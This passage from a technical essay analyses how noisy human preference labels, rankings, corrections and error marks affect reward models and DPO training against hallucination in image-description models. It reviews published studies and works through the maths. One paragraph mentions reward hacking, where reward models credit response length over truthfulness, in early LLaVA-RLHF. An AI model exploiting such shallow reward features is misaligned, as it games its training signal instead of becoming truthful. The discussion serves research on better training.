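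Claims about what an image shows are matters of fact rather than taste. If a kitchen clock in the image shows 11:20, an annotator who reads it as 3:00 has made a mistake, and that reading should not be treated as a minority preference.

A few claims in image descriptions can't be checked against the image. In Yasunaga and colleagues' pilot rounds, annotators questioned whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the photograph did not clearly show. The right label there is "can't tell", and a description that asserts either one goes beyond the image. But most claims in an ordinary description, such as what is in the room, how many there are and where they stand, can be checked one at a time. To rank descriptions, the annotator has to combine these claims into an overall judgment that mixes facts with values, and the ranking label gives no way to separate the two afterwards.

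### What disagreement does to the reward model

Suppose annotators who read the image correctly and applied one standard would prefer the first response with probability $p$. Suppose also that a fraction $e$ of the labels come out reversed, through carelessness or because someone used a different standard. The first response then wins if the label is right and it deserved to win, or if the label is wrong and it deserved to lose:

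$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If the true win rate is $p = 0.9$ and the flip rate is 0.2, the observed win rate is 0.74. The Bradley-Terry model turns a win rate into a reward gap by taking the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The true gap is 2.20, but the reward model learns a gap of 1.05, less than half, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

| Flip rate $e$ | Observed win rate when the true rate is 0.9 | Reward gap learned | Largest gap it could learn |
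|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The last column is for a pair in which one response should win every time. At a flip rate of 0.2, it wins only 80% of the time, which caps the gap at 1.39. Flipped labels shrink every penalty and also reduce the difference between the penalties for the worst errors and those for moderately bad ones. A gap that should be 2.20 becomes 1.05, while one that should be enormous becomes 1.39.

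Training the policy on the learned reward amplifies the error in the reward gap. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between two responses by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the true gap would multiply the ratio of the better response to the worse one by 81, but the learned gap multiplies it by only about 8. Lowering $\beta$ would compensate for this pair, but it would also loosen the KL penalty on every other response, including the ones with clean labels.

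If flips are purely random and the flip rate $e$ is below one half, the better response still wins more often than not, so enough labels will put the two in the right order. Flips multiply the distance between the win rate and 50% by $1-2e$, so detecting that distance for a close pair takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. At a flip rate of 0.2, that is $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8 times as many. Alternatively, three annotators can vote on each pair. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote cuts a flip rate of 0.2 to about 0.10, but it requires three times as many labels.

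In practice, annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be independent or evenly spread. Nearly everyone will notice when a description mentions a person who isn't in the image, but far fewer will check the time on a small clock. Suppose two copies of description A differ only in the time they give, and one is correct. If 30% of annotators check the clock and the rest choose at random, the correct copy wins 65% of the time, and its reward is only 0.62 higher. Now suppose the wrong copy reads a little more smoothly, so that annotators who don't check prefer it four times out of five. The correct copy then wins only 44% of the time, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong one. More labels would only reinforce this error. The formula above therefore describes the mildest kind of disagreement, because mistakes that annotators share do more damage than random ones.

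### How often people agree

Published agreement figures use different questions and different measures, so the designs matter as much as the numbers.

The study by Yasunaga and colleagues is the closest match to RLHF annotation. For image descriptions and other open-ended requests, three hired experts judged whether each of two responses was correct, then chose the better one or declared a tie. In early rounds, all three agreed on whether a response was correct 61% of the time. After annotators were instructed to look for major errors and omissions and to ignore ambiguous or subjective points, this rose to 75%. Practice may have contributed to the increase, since the instructions changed between rounds of annotation.

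Clearer instructions evidently reduce disagreement, but part of the improvement comes from making the task easier. Annotators who no longer flag small errors cannot disagree about them, although someone still has to decide whether a mistake about a clock, for example, is small. Even with clearer instructions, experts disagree on a quarter of the yes-or-no judgements.

For the comparisons, the "rate of non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%. The paper doesn't define this rate, which can't mean unanimity. The more plausible reading is that no two annotators picked opposite winners, which would happen for 56% of pairs if they chose at random among the three options. It is less likely to mean that at least two of the three annotators gave the same answer, because random choice would then score 78%, higher than the experts did. On the more plausible reading, a quarter of pairs still had at least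 one annotator who preferred the first response and another who preferred the second. Yasunaga and colleagues then dropped the pairs on which all three annotators differed or the majority called a tie, so their published benchmark is less ambiguous than the raw annotations.

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected a more detailed kind of label by asking three people per item to mark the exact words in a response that the image did not support. The dataset has 20,000 responses in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The annotators, mostly European university students, had written guidelines and trained on practice items. The responses came from three sources: a random sample of model outputs, a sample that another model had selected as likely to contain particular errors, and answers in which human writers had planted a mistake.

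Mickus and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When annotators judged whether a response contained any hallucination, alpha was 0.41 for the random sample, 0.46 for the preselected one and 0.57 for the human-written answers. They calculate alpha as if the two labels were equally likely by chance, so it equals $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the share of annotator pairs who agree. With three annotators, all three then agree on a share $(3P - 1)/2$ of the items, which allows a rough comparison with the correctness judgements.

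| What three annotators judged | All three agreed |
|---|---|
| Is the response correct? (Yasunaga and colleagues, early instructions) | 61% |
| Is the response correct? (final instructions) | 75% |
| Any hallucination? (Mickus and colleagues, random model outputs) | about 56% |
| Any hallucination? (preselected model outputs) | about 60% |
| Any hallucination? (planted by human writers) | about 68% |

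Chance alone would give 25% in every row. The second study used deliberately hard examples, with unusual objects and questions that didn't fit the picture, so people would probably agree more on ordinary photographs. Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the response, from an alpha of 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3.

Each human-written answer was supposed to contain a mistake that the annotator could find in the image. If all of them did, the right answer to "any hallucination?" was always yes, and every disagreement means that someone failed to mark an error. An alpha of 0.57 then implies that annotators missed at least one planted error in eight, assuming they worked independently. Some of those misses may have been judgement calls about what the image supports, but the annotators were trained and their whole task was to look for errors.

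Raters agree least about how severe an error is. In Zhu and colleagues' study, designers marked each generated image as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one, relative to the written brief. Alpha was 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other, slightly below the roughly 0.19 for the same designers' rankings of the designs. On more than half of the images, the raters split only between "none" and "minor". Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of images as having a major hallucination, a range that Zhu and colleagues attribute to different personal thresholds. The designers were checking images against text rather than descriptions against photographs, but the question of how bad an error is arises in both tasks.

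At the other end, *Devils in Question Relay* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 93% for captions of a video's sound and 90% for captions of its picture. Annotators compared two single-sentence captions of a clip whose soundtrack came from a different clip, and chose the better one or called them comparable. They also had written reference captions and explicit criteria, which covered accuracy, completeness and whether the caption described the wrong source. The paper doesn't give the number of annotators or pairs, so the percentages could be imprecise. Even so, people can rank consistently when the text is short and someone has already written down what is there, which counts against the idea that rankings are ambiguous by nature.

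(The term "human agreement" does not always refer to agreement between people. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, use it for the share of a model's verdicts that human reviewers accept.)

### What finer labels leave unsettled

Annotators who judge one claim at a time don't have to weigh errors and true details against each other. All four annotators in the kitchen example would mark the same two claims as false, without deciding whether a wrong time is worse than an invented person or how many true details make up for either. This part of the ambiguity is specific to labels that sum up a whole response, such as rankings or a yes-or-no verdict on correctness.

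Changing the annotation task doesn't reduce misperception. An annotator who doesn't check the clock will miss a wrong time whether the task is to rank, mark or correct. If the task is to correct, the wrong time then stays in the response that training treats as the good one. Yu and colleagues argue that corrections are clearer and easier for annotators than rankings, which is probably true for errors that people notice. They don't report an agreement rate for corrections either.

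When annotators mark the words that are wrong, they also disagree about where an error begins and ends. For the preselected model outputs, Mickus and colleagues report that two annotators' marks overlapped by 0.42 on average, measured as the number of characters both marked divided by the number either marked. The overlap fell to 0.31 when the two also had to assign the same type of error. These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is. If one person marks "3:00" and another marks "reads 3:00", they have found the same error, but their overlap is only 0.4. In one of the published examples, a model claimed that a black sheep was grazing. One annotator marked four short stretches of the answer, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked all of it, but all three called it an invention. That agreement is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the response is reliable,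 but a training method that penalizes the marked words would penalize different words depending on whose marks it used.

Annotators can also disagree about how much to infer from an image. Under Mickus and colleagues' guidelines, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Many claims about jobs, moods and intentions fall between these two cases, and people with different background knowledge will judge them differently. A rule can settle some of these claims but not all, and Mickus and colleagues say that what counts as a hallucination is often subjective.

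None of these studies had the same people both rank and mark the same image descriptions, which would be the most direct test. The closest comparison is between the designers' rankings and severity flags, where the flags did no better. But flagging severity requires the same judgement that makes ranking hard. The case for finer labels is strongest when annotators judge only whether a claim is true, and whoever designs the training decides how important it is.

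## Why does a ranking label teach so little?

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The two kitchen descriptions together contain 13 claims. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, a full record of which ones are true holds about 6 bits. A preference for A gives at most one bit, and part of that reflects how much the annotator minds each error rather than which claims are false.

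If a fraction $e$ of labels are reversed at random, the most information each label can carry falls to $1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits. Close pairs also need more labels because random flips pull the win rate towards 50%, as the previous section explained.

| Flip rate $e$ | Most a label can carry | Distance of the win rate from 50%, relative to clean labels | Labels needed for a close pair, relative to clean labels |
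|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bit | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 bit | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 bit | 0.5 | 4 |

A flip rate near 0.2 is plausible for image descriptions. In *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people compare three models' responses in all three pairings. In 14.4% of cases the choices were circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%. If a true order exists and each choice has the same independent chance $e$ of being wrong, circular choices occur with probability $e(1-e)$, so 14.4% implies a flip rate of about 0.17. At that rate a label carries about a third of a bit, so the 10,000 comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF contain roughly 400 bytes of information.

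Labels that each carry little information could still be enough, because the model can already recognize most objects and the labels only have to select among behaviours it is capable of. Twenty clear yes/no answers can identify one option among a million if each answer rules out half of the remaining options. Ranking labels rarely rule out that many, because few pairs isolate the behaviour that training is supposed to change.

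Changing the loss does not recover the lost information. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the model that minimizes the DPO loss on flipped labels inherits the same pull towards 50%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct this bias. Writing $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss on one pair, they train on

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - e\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

which on average equals the loss on clean labels. But dividing by $1-2e$ also magnifies random variation. Their bound on the remaining error is $1/(1-2e)$ times the bound for clean labels, so holding it constant still takes the extra labels shown in the table. The method also needs an estimate of the flip rate. In tests on text models with up to 30% of labels reversed, *CompassDPO* (2026) found plain DPO highly sensitive, while corrections of this kind slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

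### Three explanations for one preference

Yu and colleagues split the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people want, such as being truthful. $Y_s$ covers shallow features that correlate with being the preferred response but don't influence the judgement, such as more frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is random variation in how people and models phrase the same thing.

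Suppose an annotator picks kitchen description A because it doesn't invent a person. A is also longer, at 27 words to 17, and it introduces the bowl with "There is", while B only lists it. A reward model would predict this choice correctly whether it penalizes invented people, rewards length, or rewards the words "There is".

Credit that the reward model gives to random wording is mostly wasted. If 1,000 harmless phrases each appear in 20 pairs, with an even chance of being on the winning side each time, about 20 of them will be on the winning side at least 15 times, and the reward model may learn to favour them. With 200 pairs for each phrase, almost none will be on the winning side three quarters of the time. More labels fix this problem, which is why Yu and colleagues say that $Y_n$ increases the amount of data needed but does not bias learning.

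Crediting shallow features does more damage. If the longer response wins 70% of the pairs, a reward model that looks only at length learns to score the longer one 0.85 higher, and more pairs from the same source won't correct this. This leads to reward hacking like that seen in the first LLaVA-RLHF experiments. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also identify differences in writing style as a cause, and they draw competing responses from models of one family to keep the style similar. More labels help only if they include pairs in which the shallow feature favours the wrong response, such as a long false description that loses to a short true one.

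Yu and colleagues argue for this decomposition but give no procedure for computing its three parts. The decomposition also does not clearly account for mistakes in the winning response. When description A wins, its false time gains credit, even though it is neither wanted behaviour, nor a feature that usually goes with winning, nor a harmless choice of words.

### How fast the error falls

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how quickly a learned reward approaches the true one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x, y) = \theta^\top \phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ might be the vector that a language model computes just before its output layer. They also assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with true weights $\theta^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,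 the weights $\hat\theta$ that best fit $n$ comparisons then satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and keeping the same error with twice as many features takes about twice as many. The constant $C$ grows quickly with the range of possible rewards, so the bound shows how the required number of labels scales, but not how many to buy.

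The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from the feature differences between the compared responses, so the bound only controls error in directions in which those responses differ. If the two responses in every pair read a clock the same way, the learned weight on clock reading can be badly wrong. This matters once a policy maximizes the learned reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four possible responses in which picking the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many labels the reward was fitted to. They remove this failure by discounting responses that the data cover poorly, and they see the usual penalty for moving away from the original model as a practical version of this.

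Response length does not appear in the bound, because $\phi$ summarizes a whole response in one fixed vector. In their extension to sequences of actions, each step earns its own reward and the label depends on the difference between two totals. For the kitchen, let each true claim be worth $t$, the misread clock cost $c$ and the invented person cost $p$. Then

$$r(A) - r(B) = (7t - c) - (4t - p) = 3t + p - c$$

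A preference for A is evidence that $3t + p$ exceeds $c$. An annotator who doesn't mind invented people but values detail highly could easily give the same label as one with the opposite priorities. Only pairs with different combinations of errors can separate the three values, and longer responses add more terms to the sum. This calculation also assumes that someone has already divided the text into claims and found the false ones. A real reward model has to learn to do that too, and the bound doesn't count the labels needed for it.

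Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze more general reward functions, including neural networks, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They find that accuracy depends on the size of the reward gaps and on what they call connectivity, which is roughly how well the compared pairs determine the differences that matter at test time. They fitted reward models on 10,000 text comparisons from each of four datasets and tested all of them on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, where accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%.

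| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two weakest sets consist largely of safety comparisons, while the test covers general instructions. The number of labels is therefore of little use without a description of the pairs. Similarly, 10,000 comparisons between long and short image descriptions might teach a model almost nothing about clocks. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit when the preferred response is an edited copy of the rejected one, as it is in pairs made from human corrections.

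### An early test on text

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the placement of the reward matters. They trained GPT-2, a small text model, to write less toxic continuations, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received a single reward at the end of the text, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it.

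These sentence rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, which equals the single reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in when the reward arrives. A harmless sentence is no longer penalized for a toxic one before it. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with the single reward. Sentence rewards also needed fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent. This is good evidence that locating an error helps, although the texts had at most 48 tokens and toxicity is easier to detect from text alone than a false statement about an image.

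In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues had human annotators mark irrelevant passages, false statements and missing information in long answers to factual questions. They then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The resulting model did better in all three categories than one trained with RLHF on whole-response preferences, in both human and automatic evaluation. Annotators also agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better. This version changed both where rewards were given and how many error types they covered, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either.

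### Do longer rankings help?

An annotator who ranks several responses supplies more information than one who compares two. A clean ranking of $K$ responses holds up to $\log_2 K!$ bits, or 4.6 bits for four responses. It also yields $K(K-1)/2$ training pairs, but some are redundant. If a consistent annotator prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C adds no information. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently than splitting it into pairs, although both methods find the right reward under the paper's assumptions.

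Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained a multimodal model on longer rankings without human rankers. They collected responses from LLaVA models of different sizes and ranked them by model size, assuming that larger models usually write better responses, with a reference answer at the top. They then corrected the order with an automatic check that compared the noun phrases and sentences in each response with the reference. They trained with the DPO loss on every pair in the ranking, plus a term that keeps the best response probable. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, had a hallucination rate of 61% on MMHal-Bench.

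| Responses ranked | Pairs | Most a clean ranking can carry | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 bit | 47% | 2.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 bits | 42% | 2.88 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 35% | 3.17 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 bits | 41% | 2.96 |

Going from two responses to four removed hallucinations from 11 or 12 of the benchmark's 96 answers. Adding a fifth made the results worse, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues tentatively attribute to noise in the ranking.

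Longer rankings also produce more training pairs, so the table alone can't show that the ranking itself helps. Another of their comparisons holds the number of pairs at three. Neighbouring pairs from four responses gave a rate of 40%, compared with 44% for all the pairs from three responses. More varied responses may help a little, but the difference is about four answers.

They also found that a better winner doesn't always make a better pair. When the worst of the four responses was the loser, the rate was 57% after training with the second-best as the winner and 51% with the third-best. A closer pair probably differs in fewer irrelevant ways, which would reduce the wasted credit. But annotators are also more likely to rank close pairs in the wrong order, and Pukdee and colleagues found in simulations that making the rejected responses extremely good lowers connectivity. Closeness alone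 isn't enough. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues created worse responses by randomly changing words, the rate was 46% instead of 35%, perhaps because random changes don't resemble the mistakes that models make.

*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) ranks images instead of responses. It keeps the preferred answer fixed and covers an important object in the photograph step by step. For the answer "the clock reads 11:20", a list of five would run from the full photograph to one with the clock completely hidden. Training makes the answer less probable as the clock disappears, so the model has to rely on the image. *LPOI* adds this ranking loss to ordinary DPO on response pairs.

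On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a false object fell from 49.7% to 42.3% with DPO and to 24.3% with LPOI. mDPO, which contrasts the photograph with a single random crop, achieved much of that gain without a long list. It reached 30.7%, and on MMHal-Bench it tied with LPOI at 59%. LPOI's coverage on AMBER was 51.9%, slightly above the original model's 49.8%, so shorter descriptions do not explain the improvement.

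The evidence on list length is weaker. With another model, Idefics2-8B, lists of three, four and five images gave Object HalBench rates of 7.3%, 6.7% and 5.3%, but the untrained model was at 6.3%. A separate run with three-image lists and half the data reached 5.7%, so the trend could be noise. On MMHal-Bench, all three lengths gave 36%.

### Labels, annotator hours and compute

Papers may call a method efficient because it needs fewer labels, less annotator time or less computation. Yu and colleagues count labels when they compare their 1,400 examples with LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000. But each of their examples is a response in which annotators corrected 2.65 segments on average, or about 3,700 corrections in total, whereas each LLaVA-RLHF example is a single choice.

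In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes and paid $1.65, as did comparing all six pairs among four answers. For the same time and money, the marked errors produced the better model, although comparing gave six labels for each marked answer. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

Methods that save human effort can require more computation. Wu and colleagues' sentence rewards needed fewer training steps but more calls to the reward model. The automatic rankings by Zhang, Wu and colleagues required responses from models of up to 34 billion parameters and six training pairs for each prompt. LPOI needs no human labels beyond the original pairs, but its lists increase the computation for each training example. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues therefore compared the methods on Idefics2-8B, giving each 20 hours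 on one GPU. The MMHal-Bench hallucination rate was 38% for LPOI, 42% for mDPO and 51% for DPO. LPOI therefore kept its lead over DPO at equal compute, but its lead over mDPO was only about four answers.

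## Does it help to have people correct the wrong words?

Yu and colleagues had annotators correct responses instead of ranking them. They collected about 1,400 prompts, taking some from an existing training set and having GPT-4 write others that asked for image descriptions. They then generated responses with Muffin, the multimodal model they wanted to improve. Annotators rewrote only the hallucinated segments, making an average of 2.65 corrections per response. Each preference pair consists of the edited text as the preferred response and Muffin's original as the rejected one.

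In kitchen description A, an annotator would change "3:00" to "11:20". Together, the original and corrected versions show where the error was and what the right answer is, which a preference for A over B does not. They have almost the same length and wording, so a model has few irrelevant differences to learn from.

Correcting description B removes the invented person but doesn't add the missing clock, so the pair teaches the model nothing about coverage. The new words may also be ones the model would hardly ever have produced itself. And if Muffin can't read the clock at its image resolution, training it to prefer "11:20" rewards guessing, as does supervised training on over-detailed descriptions.

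### Marking errors without correcting them

A simpler label marks the false words without correcting them. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, built a dataset of such labels, M-HalDetect. They used the model InstructBLIP to generate four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators, who had passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy, sorted the segments of each description into accurate, inaccurate and analysis, meaning interpretation that goes beyond what the image shows. They could answer "unsure" as a last resort. Unmarked words counted as accurate.

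These labels contain no pairs, so ordinary DPO does not apply. Gunjal and colleagues instead treat each segment on its own. Let $\rho_\theta(z)$ be the probability of segment $z$ under the policy, given everything before it, divided by its probability under the reference model. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \sigma(\pm\,\beta \log \rho_\theta(z))\big]$$

with a plus sign for accurate segments and a minus sign for inaccurate ones. Training makes the first kind more probable and the second kind less probable. DPO's derivation needs a second response to cancel the constant $Z(x)$, so this loss borrows the form of DPO without its mathematical justification.

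InstructBLIP still became more accurate after training. On 50 new images, human checkers found that 83% of the words in its factual statements were accurate, up from 71%. The share of false words fell from 29% to 17%, the 41% reduction that Gunjal and colleagues report. They also trained a reward model on the marks and used it to pick the best of 64 descriptions. This method reached 87% accuracy, but it requires generating 64 descriptions for each one a user sees.

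In a variation of the experiment that penalized analysis as well as false statements, marking did not improve accuracy, which was 70% after training. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends with a sentence of analysis. A model that learns to avoid that sentence may keep describing after it has run out of accurate things to mention.

Penalizing some words makes others more likely, but the marks don't determine which ones. If an annotator marks "3:00" as false, the model might switch to 11:20, to 4:00 or to no time at all. Yu and colleagues object that M-HalDetect's feedback doesn't include the right answer, which leaves it too incomplete to teach the boundary between true and false. The safest replacement is often a vaguer one, and Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the descriptions had become slightly more generic.

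*HalLoc* (2025) adds that M-HalDetect's segments are long enough to include true words along with false ones, so a penalty on a segment also falls on the true words. HalLoc provides 155,000 examples with labels for individual tokens and for the type of error. These finer labels reduce the penalty on true words, but they still don't supply the right answer.

### A loss that counts corrected words five times

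Yu and colleagues also changed DPO to make more use of the corrections. Ordinary DPO scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token counts equally. Their version, dense DPO, takes a weighted average instead:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

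Here $y_u$ is the unchanged text, $y_c$ is the corrected text and $\gamma$ is the extra weight, set to 5. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

If annotators changed 8 of the 80 tokens in a response, the changed tokens make up 10% of the score with equal weights. With $\gamma = 5$, they count as 40 out of $N = 72 + 40 = 112$, or 36%. The weight applies per token, so a long error counts for more than a short one. An invented sentence about a person would get several times the weight of "3:00", regardless of which mistake matters more to the reader.

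The rise from 10% to 36% overstates what the weighting changes, because much of the unchanged text has no effect in plain DPO either. Suppose the corrected and original responses share their first $m$ tokens. Each of these tokens follows the same text in both versions, so it has the same probability in both, and the two copies cancel when DPO subtracts one score from the other:

$$\log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)} = \sum_{i > m} \log \rho_\theta(y_{w,i}) \;-\; \sum_{i > m} \log \rho_\theta(y_{l,i})$$

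where $\rho_\theta(y_{w,i})$ is the probability ratio for token $i$ given the tokens before it. The wrong time comes at the very end of kitchen description A, so everything before it cancels. Plain DPO already compares little more than "11:20" with "3:00". Unchanged text after a correction does not cancel exactly, because the words before it differ, but the effect is probably small unless the later text depends on the correction. The weight of 5 therefore mainly boosts the corrected words relative to the text that follows the first correction.

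Yu and colleagues divide by $N$ so that longer responses do not get higher scores. In the 80-token example, this also gives each corrected token a weight of 5/112, or about 0.045, compared with 1 in plain DPO. With the same $\beta$, a given change in the probability of a corrected token therefore moves the dense score about 22 times less than the plain one. The loss takes longer to flatten out, so the policy can move further from the reference model, as it would with a much smaller $\beta$. If the plain version in their experiments used the ordinary sum, the two losses differed both in how they weighted tokens and in how strongly they kept the policy near the reference model.

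Dividing by $N$ also undoes some of the cancellation. If the original has only 4 wrong tokens where the correction has 8, $N$ is 92 for the original and 112 for the correction, so the shared opening gets a slightly different weight in each. Taken literally, the formula then pushes the probability of the correct opening down a little. The push on each token is only about 4% of the push on a corrected token, but it adds up over a long opening.

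### What the training achieved

On MHumanEval, a 146-item test judged by people, the share of Muffin's responses with a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. This relative reduction is smaller, at 26%, but it means 28 fewer responses with an error, too many to be due to chance. On Object HalBench, which counts only common objects in detailed descriptions, the share of responses with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%.

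Training all of the model's parameters took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. Seven passes through 1,400 pairs in batches of 32 come to only about 300 updates. But most of the speedup over PPO comes from using DPO, which would be about as fast on the same number of ranked pairs.

The corrections account for only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2's short questions and stopped randomly cropping the training images. Cropping can remove an object that the text still mentions, which teaches the model to describe things that aren't in the image. Their ablations on MHumanEval show how much each part contributed.

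| Version of the model | False object | Wrong position | Wrong number | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2, no corrections | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with plain DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% |
| Full RLHF-V | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone produced half of the overall 19.2-point drop and most of the drop in wrong numbers. It did not reduce false objects or wrong positions, which improved only when the corrections were added. This is the best evidence in the paper that the corrections taught the model something that ordinary question-answering data did not.

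The benchmark's make-up helps to explain the split. Yu and colleagues report a separate rate for its 96 questions from MMHal-Bench. If that rate and the overall one come from the same human judgements, subtraction gives the results for the 50 long descriptions. Muffin hallucinated in 43 of the 50, the VQAv2 version in 39 and the full model in 31, still about three in five. On the 96 questions, the counts were 66, 56 and 50. Training on VQAv2's short questions therefore helped mainly with the benchmark's short questions, while the corrections accounted for most of the improvement on long descriptions.

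Dense DPO beat plain DPO by two points, or three responses out of 146. It did better on positions (by six responses) and worse on numbers (by four), and the two were level on objects. A rate near 55% on a sample of this size has a standard error of about four points, so the experiment cannot show that the weighting helps. Leaving out image cropping made a difference of about six responses, though the version with cropping had fewer false objects.

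Yu and colleagues argue that corrections also teach the model not to invent objects just because they fit the scene, such as a person in a kitchen. They compared how often models falsely mention a scene's ten most common objects, first across all images and then in images of that scene. In kitchens, the rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9% for RLHF-V and from 18.9% to 23.9% for LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over four scenes, it rose by 1.7 points for RLHF-V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. But RLHF-V started from a much lower rate, and both averages rose by a little over 40% in relative terms. The training seems to have reduced invented objects of all kinds, without especially reducing those that the scene suggests.

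It is less clear whether the descriptions lost detail. GPT-4 rated RLHF-V's answers on MMHal-Bench as more informative than Muffin's, but RLHF-V's score for detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench fell from 79.7 to 75.3. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V. Yu and colleagues do not report coverage, so false objects on Object HalBench could have fallen partly because the model names fewer objects overall.

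### Do 200 corrections equal 2,200 rankings?

Yu and colleagues' main evidence for sample efficiency comes from training the same model on either their own corrections or 2,200 human rankings about hallucination from the LLaVA-RLHF data. With only 200 corrected responses, the model's hallucination rate on MHumanEval was similar to its rate with all 2,200 rankings, and the rate kept falling as they added more corrections.

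The two datasets differed in more than the type of label. Muffin generated the responses that annotators corrected, so half of every corrected pair was text that the model itself would produce. A LLaVA model generated the responses in the ranked pairs. The prompts also differed, since LLaVA-RLHF used the last turn of conversations about images, while many of the corrected responses answered requests for detailed descriptions, which also make up a third of the test.

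Which model produced the responses probably matters a good deal. When Yu and colleagues used their data and method on LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin. This gap is consistent with corrections working best on the model whose mistakes they correct, though other differences between the models could explain some of it. The LLaVA-RLHF rankings had the same disadvantage when Yu and colleagues used them to train Muffin, because they ranked another model's responses.

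The label count also makes corrections look more efficient than they are, since 200 corrected responses contain about 530 separate corrections. Taken at face value, the result means corrections save annotator time if correcting one response takes less than eleven times as long as making one ranking.

In a fair test, people would rank two Muffin responses to each prompt and also correct one of them, and researchers would then train one model on the rankings and another on the corrections. Yu and colleagues did not run this experiment.

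### A closer comparison on text

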